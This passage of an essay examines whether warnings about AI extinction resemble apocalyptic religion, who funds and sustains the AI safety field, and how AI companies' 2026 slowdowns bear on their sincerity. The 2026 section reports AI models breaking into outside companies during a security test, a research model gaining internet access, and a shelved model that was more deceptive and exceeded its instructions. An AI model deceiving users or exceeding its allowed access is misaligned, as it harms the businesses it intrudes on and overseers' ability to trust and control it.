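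| Thiel | Yes, from an age he thinks has stagnated | Yes, but he wants to delay the end | Yes, as a Christian | In part |
| Owners of private refuges | Some distrust of society | No | No | No |

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil show all three marks, as expected, since Geraci developed the comparison from books like theirs. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes both men as frustrated with the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. Moravec wrote that the worst aspect of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Their new world is virtual, and intelligent machines live there alongside people who have copied their minds into computers. These people can have robotic or simulated bodies, and never have to die because they can make more copies of themselves. They may even "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Eventually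 machines will spread through space and turn ordinary matter into something that thinks.

Moravec's future also has an equivalent of damnation. In a passage quoted by Hughes, he warns that humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten, meaning that faster minds will use their matter and energy for other purposes. Kurzweil is more cheerful. He expects the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms life beyond recognition, in 2045, when he would be 97. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that people who predict this sort of escape from death usually expect it within their own lifetimes. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025) reports that Kurzweil eventually said yes when the Associated Press asked him whether AI was his religion.

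However, Kurzweil argues from measured trends in computing. Anyone can check those trends or dispute how far they will continue, but the prophecies in the Book of Revelation can't be tested this way. Hughes cites historians of technology who object that Kurzweil ignores trends that stalled.

The anthropologist Beth Singler found similar hopes at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain in 2016. Most of the roughly 60 attendees were young men. One speaker wanted to use technology to eliminate suffering and make people happier from birth. Singler calls this "existential hope" and thinks it grows out of anxiety about life as it is. When she suggested that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded rather like talk of God, the members strongly denied it. The resemblance doesn't prove that their ideas came from religion, but people can be wrong about where their ideas come from, so their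 denial isn't conclusive either.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, are harder to classify as apocalyptic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to agree to stop its development. The AI they describe would not separate the righteous from the wicked, since people who believed the warning would die along with everyone else, and no better world for humans would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the present world to continue and are not alienated from it. Their forecast is therefore eschatological rather than apocalyptic in Geraci's terms.

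"Avertive" is a better description of people worried about AI, because they think people can still prevent the disaster. Religion News Service compares their warnings to those of religious prophets because both offer safety on a condition. Prophets offer it to the faithful, and people worried about AI offer it if AI shares human values. But many ordinary warnings are conditional too, such as a dentist's warning about sugar, so a condition doesn't by itself make a warning apocalyptic.

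Yudkowsky's past also supports the comparison. He co-founded his institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, and began warning about it after concluding that it would not be kind by default. He still hopes that people will one day live much longer and become far more intelligent. A critic can fairly say that he kept his earlier vision of heaven and added the possibility of never reaching it. But the warning doesn't depend on that vision, because someone who only wants to have grandchildren in an ordinary world has just as much reason to fear a machine that would kill them.

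Singler's example of "existential despair" comes from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko imagined a future AI that wanted to help humanity and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To encourage people to build it, the AI might punish those who had known it was possible but hadn't helped, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Just hearing about this AI, which became known as Roko's Basilisk, would put a person at risk. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had psychologically damaged some readers, and banned the topic. Some members said they had heard the same idea in Sunday School.

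The Basilisk is the most religious-looking idea to come out of the forum, with judgement, eternal punishment and a duty to spread the word. But it is weak evidence that warnings of extinction are religious too, because the Basilisk would judge each person by what they did, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would kill people without caring about them.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, speaks openly about the end of the world in religious terms. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power before Christ returns. Shortly before the lectures, Fauria reported that Thiel thinks AI could help bring about the Antichrist. But newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he was more worried about people who want to stop technology. Thiel expects a would-be ruler of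 the world to win power by promising safety from dangers such as nuclear war and AI. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as the sort of people he meant.

Thiel has complained for years that most technology has stagnated since the 1970s, which is a kind of alienation. Christianity promises him a new world and a resurrected body, and he has funded research on ageing. He is the only one of the four cases who meets Cohn's requirement that salvation be supernatural. But many of Cohn's rebels wanted to bring on the final struggle, whereas Thiel is interested in the *katechon*, a force in the New Testament that holds back the end.

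His example is awkward for critics who say that warnings of extinction are disguised religion, because he has the most openly apocalyptic beliefs of any technologist and yet treats those warnings as a threat. His fear also has a secular basis, since a permanent world dictatorship could count as an existential risk even if nobody died. His habit of naming people is more troubling. Hughes warns that violence can follow when millenarians give particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world, as the Unabomber did with engineers. The same warning applies to anyone who thinks a particular laboratory is about to kill everybody.

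Thiel has also tried to build a refuge in New Zealand. He bought land there, but in 2022 the local council refused permission for his planned lodge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been building a compound in Hawaii with an underground shelter, which he has likened to a basement. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance".

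Insurance is a good word for buying a shelter. The owner expects riots, a war or a pandemic, and hopes to come out afterwards into a world that still recognises land ownership. Hughes describes similar behaviour before 1 January 2000, when people worried about a widespread computer fault bought generators, guns and food. A shelter is only useful if some people survive, so buying one suggests that the owner fears something short of extinction. It doesn't show that the owner finds catastrophe exciting, because people also buy insurance against events they simply want to avoid.

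Space colonies come closer to meeting Geraci's criteria. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos have both defended them as a way to safeguard humanity, according to *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021). A colony on Mars would literally be a new world, but not a heavenly one, since Mars is a freezing desert.

### The case that AI warnings are repackaged religion

Some critics argue that the whole discussion of AI's future is religion in a new form. They point to its resemblance to apocalyptic belief, and say that technologists inherited the old stories or that the same fear of death produces both. Some conclude that the warnings are better evidence about the people giving them than about AI.

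Examples of religious language are easy to find. Fauria quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who left Google and began warning about AI, as saying that AI "really is godlike". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky". In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes a church called Way of the Future, which the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered to worship a god based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and announced its return two years later. Epstein thinks technologists repeat religious ideas because they, like everyone else, are afraid of death and want to feel in control.

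Epstein's examples mostly concern hope. Levandowski wanted to worship AI, and a Mormon transhumanist whom Epstein interviewed sees the singularity and the resurrection of the dead as the same thing. Epstein relies on Roko's Basilisk to illustrate fear, and he considers it more influential than Levandowski's church. But he doesn't say how many people believe in it, and the forum where it began suppressed it.

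Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI can be seen as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. This comparison has become less convincing because AI systems now improve every few months, while people waiting for the Second Coming have no similar progress to point to.

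The argument applies more directly to warnings in Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages and finds each of them in talk about AI:

1. The world is flawed, as human bodies and minds are.
2. A prophecy announces great change, in this case the arrival of superintelligence.
3. A time of suffering follows, as people lose their jobs.
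4. Humanity's survival is at stake, because the machine may not share human values.
5. Someone intervenes to save it, in this case the researchers who make AI safe.
6. Utopia arrives, with abundance and perhaps digital immortality.

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Thelot, however, has to combine the beliefs of people who disagree to fill all six stages. The first and last stages come largely from transhumanists like Kurzweil, and the fourth from people who fear extinction. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as necessary for paradise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would make any human paradise impossible. A few people, including some who run AI companies, hold most of the six beliefs, and the comparison fits them better.

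### Why the resemblance proves little

Two stories can have the same form without one coming from the other. "Something terrible is coming, but we can prevent it if we act" is a natural way to describe any avoidable danger. Critics who want to show that such a story came from religion need evidence of how the ideas were passed on.

Some of the hopeful forecasts have a traceable link to religious thought. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that evolution was leading humanity towards union with God at an "Omega Point". Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, traces Teilhard's interest in evolution and intelligence to a moonlit night in the trenches of the First World War. Hughes notes that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber borrowed the term "Omega" for the singularity. Religious ideas may also have reached the LessWrong community through its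 members' upbringing. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without any, so most had probably encountered religion at home.

Geraci adds a comparison with Japan, where people have included robots in Buddhist and Shinto tradition. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced industrial robots, and robots had a place in sacred life without having to bring about the end of history. This suggests that religious background influences what people hope to get from machines, though Japan also differs from America in its economy, its films and much else.

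In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, Chinese participants thought extinction was much more likely than American participants did. If fear of extinction came mainly from Christianity, we would expect the opposite. But China has millenarian traditions of its own, including Buddhist uprisings, so the result doesn't rule out every religious explanation. The question also covered all causes of extinction, not just AI.

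The modern idea of extinction also has a scientific history. Harper describes how Darwin made extinction seem a routine part of evolution, and so a danger that people might foresee and prevent. Many of the British intellectuals who took up this idea in the early twentieth century were eugenicists, who wanted to control human breeding and thought that civilisation would collapse without it. Harper argues that eugenics has returned among people who study existential risk, often under names such as "bioenhancement" and "transhumanism". He calls their aim of preventing extinction laudable, but wants them to face this history. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* argues that Geraci overlooks race, and that talk of existential risk is a strategy for maintaining white dominance. Christianity, eugenics and racial politics may all have influenced the field, but because the same warnings fit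 all three explanations, the fit is not strong evidence for any of them.

Even a proven religious origin wouldn't make a warning false. Thelot's example of the fifth stage is a group of scientists who work out how to divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, even if the plan to stop one closely follows the plot of Revelation. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

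Hughes thinks that apocalyptic anxiety can even be useful. Before 2000, it helped persuade governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars repairing old software and replacing computers, and many analysts believe that this prevented serious failures. Others still dispute whether the work was worth the cost. (Whether past false alarms should make people doubt a new one is a separate matter.)

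People on several sides of the AI debate also find the comparison convenient for attacking their opponents. Thelot uses it against those who fear extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, uses it against AI companies, telling Fauria that they are in a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". CenSAMM notes that liberal political writers have long used millenarian language to dismiss opponents on the left and right as fanatics.

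Another objection, which Moynihan made in his history of the idea of extinction, is that extinction without meaning is the opposite of an apocalypse. The study of religion supports him, since Hughes found very few movements that expected an absolute end without redemption. Even after Ragnarök, the Norse end of the world, a few survivors live in peace on a new earth. Hughes thinks the idea of an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times. If so, people who warn of extinction have dropped the redemption that comforted believers, and critics can't use that comfort to explain why the subject attracts people who warn about it.

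But a person can give up the promise of heaven and still believe they have a special part to play. This is Hughes's messianic error, and it may explain the attraction better than a longing for the end does. It would apply to anyone who thinks that only their small group can prevent human extinction. Tegmark sees it in the leaders of the four big American AI companies, who in his view all preach that AI is so dangerous that "I have to do it and nobody else".

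## The community, money and company interests behind AI warnings

Several of the company leaders whom Tegmark criticises got the idea that AI is dangerous from a group that, in the 1990s, would probably have fitted into one lecture hall. Critics see a small circle with unusual beliefs and rich friends persuading the world to share its fears. Some add that AI companies now have a commercial reason to sustain those fears.

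### From a mailing list to an industry

The group met on email lists for transhumanists, especially the Extropians list, which began in 1991. Members argued about extending life, copying minds and building superhuman machines. Bostrom took part as a graduate student, and Yudkowsky as a teenager who had never attended high school. Shared reading and argument held the group together. Anyone with a modem could join, and a person with a strange worry could find the few others who had thought about it.

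Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Two internet entrepreneurs funded it at first, and Thiel later gave more than a million dollars. From 2006 the institute ran a regular Singularity Summit, where researchers could meet investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg got to know Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of the first investors in their AI company, DeepMind.

Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, which gave the subject prestige. Journalists and officials were more willing to hear about extinction from an Oxford philosopher than from people on a mailing list. The institute also paid a few academics to work in the field, until the university closed it in 2024.

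LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, brought in many more people. He had written hundreds of essays on how to reason well, and regulars told newcomers to read them. Some readers came for advice on thinking clearly and only later started to worry about AI.

Most of the money came through effective altruism. Ord and MacAskill, who were also at Oxford, began in 2009 by asking people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty, and later concluded that preventing extinction might do more good. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance, became the main funder, and its large grants let people work full time on a concern that had once been a hobby. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that it had awarded 196 million dollars in grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of this was for existential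 risk.

University groups recruited students into AI safety. By the early 2020s, a student could join a reading group, get free career advice from an effective altruist charity, and apply to a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

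Fear that others would build AI carelessly helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies now racing to build it. Founders of AI companies came to worry about AI partly through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended the book publicly and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. Early in 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because they didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Dario Amodei and others later left OpenAI, in part over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long worried about extinction, led its first large funding round.

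In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how the president of the European Commission soon repeated the statement to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people issuing such warnings, to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for AI.

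Friends, jobs and grants attract people to most subjects, so this history can explain much of the field's growth without assuming that catastrophe itself attracted them. It explains the earliest members less well, because worrying about superhuman machines brought them almost no money and a fair amount of ridicule. They must have had other reasons, such as a love of strange ideas or a belief that the argument was right.

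### How the community sustains itself

The most detailed study of this community is Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They ask how it develops and maintains itself. An epistemic community, in their sense, is a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They describe the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then analyse four places where members pass on ideas and create new ones:

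- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is close gives a student a reason to change careers. The student learns from the community's forums which problems matter, writes a paper on one of them, and perhaps wins a prize from a funder who already thought it mattered. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the same assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating the community's claims needs to understand the moral convictions connected to them.

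The study began in 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some of Bankman-Fried's grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester, and that the recipients might not have asked what ideological project the money supported. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but it grew.

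She also kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." This is only an anecdote, but it fits badly with the charge that excitement about the end of the world draws people in, since someone who joins for the company might just as well have joined a group that has nothing to do with catastrophe.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, classes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography and takes from it a warning about monoculture, in which everyone comes to share the same blind spots. An ethnography can show how ideas circulate, but not how common each belief is or whether the beliefs are true. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms and have their own conferences,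 funders and favourite papers. The phrase "epistemic culture" comes from a sociologist's study of particle physicists and molecular biologists. People don't treat the existence of such a culture among physicists as a reason to doubt that electrons exist.

A community that doesn't check its own work would be a better sign of trouble. Navaie reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, or keeping AI in line with human values. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, only one person classified the papers, and the pilot had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, where independent replication isn't routine either. Still, if the full study finds the same, newcomers who trust the community's results will often be relying on the original researchers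 alone.

### Criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were insiders when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. They think studying global catastrophe is vital but object to the field's dominant framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being, so creating more happy people is good.

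Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold even one of these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Yet Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends partly on such views. Cremer and Kemp point out that the definition covers both a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology.

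Bostrom could reply that putting two outcomes in one category doesn't make them equally bad. A more general reply is that one can argue for preventing extinction without any of the three beliefs, by considering only the people alive now. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, and that a belief can be unrepresentative and still be right. Their objection is strongest against researchers who use Bostrom's definition to set priorities for everyone without mentioning the assumptions behind it.

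Their account of the paper's reception drew a stronger reaction. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. According to Cremer, some reviewers, often senior scholars, told them that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

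Several funders replied below the post. MacAskill apologised for what the critics had gone through and offered to fund similar criticism. Another grant-maker promised that the paper wouldn't count against them or their institutions, and a third wrote that the people who had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but they can't show that researchers had been speaking freely. Scholars who expect punishment will keep quiet even if nobody intends to punish them, and it is natural to expect it when one foundation funds so much of a field.

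Other readers thought the paper wasn't very good. One called it poorly argued because it tried to cover too much, and asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant. The same commenter said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Others objected strongly, and one said that if such views were more common in the community than they had thought, Cremer and Kemp's case would be stronger.

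Some critics did get money, so funding did not depend on complete agreement. Thorstad developed his objections to longtermist mathematics at an Oxford institute with Open Philanthropy funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk, and one of the winners argued that an AI was less than 1% likely to deceive its trainers by default. But funders can more easily support a critic who accepts that the subject is important and disputes a probability than one who wants to break up the funders, which was one of Cremer's proposals.

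### An ideology with seven names

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a single ideology drives both the warnings about AI and its development. They call it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the LessWrong community, and cosmism is a vision of humanity spreading through space and merging with machines. Their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, traces the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to the eugenics movement.

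In the same interview with Hendrix, Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, said the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. In Torres's account, Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they believed superhuman AI would be the pivotal moment in history, bringing either utopia or extinction. Google bought the company later, hoping to make money. Torres also thinks we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today without these ideologies.

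The first part of this claim is plausible because the founders had contacts with the Singularity Institute, but the last part is much too strong. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 about machines that would outstrip us and take control, decades before anyone used most of the seven labels. The scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s hoped to reproduce every feature of human intelligence.

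The main answer to Gebru and Torres is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan questions whether the label is informative, since it covers both people who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible and people who want governments to forbid it. A theory that puts Kurzweil and today's Yudkowsky in one camp can't predict what either will do about AI. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that the two men more or less agree about what is at stake, but so did supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. The link to eugenics, which Harper also describes, doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, and neither would a religious origin.

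The ideological critique is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that warnings are marketing. If Torres is right, many founders really believed that AI could kill everyone, and some started companies because of that belief.

### Does talk of doom pay?

People who think the warnings serve AI companies usually argue that talk of doom makes the products look powerful, attracts investors, and steers regulation in a direction the companies like.

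The historian David Brock coined the phrase "wishful worries" for worries about problems that it would be nice to have. Someone who worries that gene editing will produce a race of geniuses assumes that it can. Nobody wants to face extinction, but a company that says its next product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product will be extraordinarily capable.

An early example came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible paragraphs, because it feared people would misuse it. Newspapers around the world covered the program, which they might otherwise have ignored. OpenAI released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

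But most industries don't advertise this way. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products did harm, and airlines don't promote themselves by predicting crashes. AI companies can be franker because their most serious warnings are about future systems. A customer choosing a chatbot to answer emails today isn't put off by a warning about what a different system might do in 2029, and may even be impressed by it.

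*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest argument about investment. Deep hype is excitement about a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date. The promise is nearly impossible to check, so the excitement can last for years, whereas ordinary hype fades when a short-term promise fails. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, from what AGI means to whether humanity will survive it. Talk of extinction also lets venture capitalists present a risky investment as a moral duty to protect humanity's future.

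The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by leading figures in AI. It shows how warnings could attract money, but doesn't compare companies that warn with companies that don't. Such a comparison might weaken the theory, since Nvidia, which makes AI chips, became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, a chief executive who dismisses talk of doom. Anthropic fits the theory better. Tallinn led its first large funding round and Bankman-Fried its second, both drawn by its concern for safety, so the warnings helped it raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Sales probably did more to attract the far larger sums that followed. Investors can also check more than they could in 2019, because the companies now have products, customers and revenue.

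Evidence for the third premise, about regulation, is mixed. A company that defines "safety" can influence which harms lawmakers worry about. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studies corporate talk of safety as a form of power. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency for powerful AI, and TIME reported that OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Both actions fit the cynical view. In 2024, however, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian bill that would have required precautions against catastrophes from the most expensive models. Companies that wanted such rules to keep out smaller rivals should have welcomed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it.

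Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI years before anyone was selling chatbots, so companies can't have invented the fear to promote their products, although they may have found it useful since.

### What the companies did in 2026

A company's actions can reveal more than its statements about whether it believes its warnings, but only if a company that just wanted publicity would have acted differently. Continuing to build AI doesn't settle the question, because a frightened company might also continue if it thought that stopping alone would hand the lead to a more reckless rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies in this position, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* complained of the same competitive pressure. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the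 obvious retort that the industry could theoretically stop the work it was asking Washington to stop. The dilemma is real, but an insincere company would also use it as an excuse.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and mentioned that the company's warnings had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

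Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the six-week delay would help. In his group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so it was likely to find six weeks too short, but it called the essay a step in the right direction.

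Two or three days is a small benefit to the public, but Anthropic's sincerity is better judged by how much the delay hurt the company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A firm could lose customers by releasing a model late, even if the delay hardly changed when AI became dangerous. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is limited evidence, and the essay contained other news, but investors evidently did not think caution would ruin the company. The delay is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

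Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This is somewhat better evidence, because those people are scarce and reassigning them is a much bigger sacrifice than issuing a press release. The company's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones is harder to judge. Lifland thinks it would do more than the training delay, and would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. But Amodei called it an experiment, and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

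People on both sides of the argument remain unimpressed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he didn't believe Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow down was genuine. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is afraid of superhuman AI and compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential. Amodei would presumably spend less time on the benefits if he only wanted to spread fear, but someone with AI to sell might promote both its dangers and its benefits.

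OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay because they followed accidents. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during a security test in July. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early signs that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was again pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

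Any company would want to stop software that had broken into other businesses, if only to avoid lawsuits, so these pauses could reflect either fear of extinction or ordinary prudence. OpenAI was also short of computing power that September. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar plan just as Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Less training would have freed chips for customers, though there is no evidence that this was the motive.

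Later that month OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had failed the company's alignment tests and was more deceptive than its predecessors. This is better evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, because it gave up sales and got unflattering headlines. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company could shelve it without fearing a catastrophe. OpenAI released a successor in November.

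Resignations are better evidence about individuals than about companies. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most sought-after employers in technology. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. People rarely risk that much for a belief they don't hold. A resignation can also bring fame, as Coxon's did, but nobody could have counted on 110 million views.

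These departures are evidence against the theory that companies orchestrate the warnings, since the people who left accused their employers of recklessness. Some employees stay because they think they can do more good inside, so the departures don't show that everyone who stayed is insincere. Bengio disagrees with those employees, and in October he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. If they all left, the companies would lose the people most likely to object.

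Outsiders would learn more if they could check what the companies do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were "a good first step", but said the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace. Amodei has proposed a law that would place independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, with roughly the same access as an employee. A company that was only pretending to be careful would have good reason to oppose such a law.

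## What dystopian fiction does to its audience

Stories about machines wiping out humanity are much older than commercial AI. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill almost everyone. Critics such as Ball suspect that a century of similar stories has caused much of today's alarm about AI.

Dystopian fiction could change what people believe is likely, what they fear, what they think is justified, or what they can imagine. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may be able to picture a war against robots in detail without expecting one. Films that only make a disaster easier to picture could still draw people to the subject without making their forecasts worse. But people tend to judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily (the availability heuristic), so a vivid picture of a disaster could also lead them to expect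 it.

### What people think is justified

The best experiments are about political violence. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, tested two series of novels and films that are popular with young people. In *The Hunger Games*, a wealthy capital makes children from poorer districts fight to the death on television, until the districts rebel. *Divergent* takes place in a future Chicago where everyone must join one of five factions. Participants read a passage from one of the novels and watched scenes from the film. They then rated how justified various actions are if people see a government as unjust, using a slider that ran from "Never justifiable" (0) to "Always justifiable" (100). These were the average ratings for armed rebellion:

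| Participants | No media | Dystopian fiction | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 272 adults recruited online | 13 | 22 (*Hunger Games*), 24 (*Divergent*) | None |
| About 400 students | 22 | 31 (*Hunger Games*) | *Fast and Furious*: no significant rise |
| About 290 students | 24 | 29 (*Hunger Games*) | Real protest news: 23 |

In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Jones and Paris wrote that support for violent action typically rose by about eight percentage points. That means eight points on the slider, not eight more people in every hundred willing to take up arms. Even after the dystopian scenes, the average rating for armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always".

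Jones and Paris conclude from their comparison groups that the story itself, in which downtrodden people revolt against a cruel elite, caused the rise. Scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but have no dystopian politics, had no significant effect. Other students read news reports and watched footage of the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014, with tear gas, rock-throwing and bloody injuries, and their attitudes hardly changed either.

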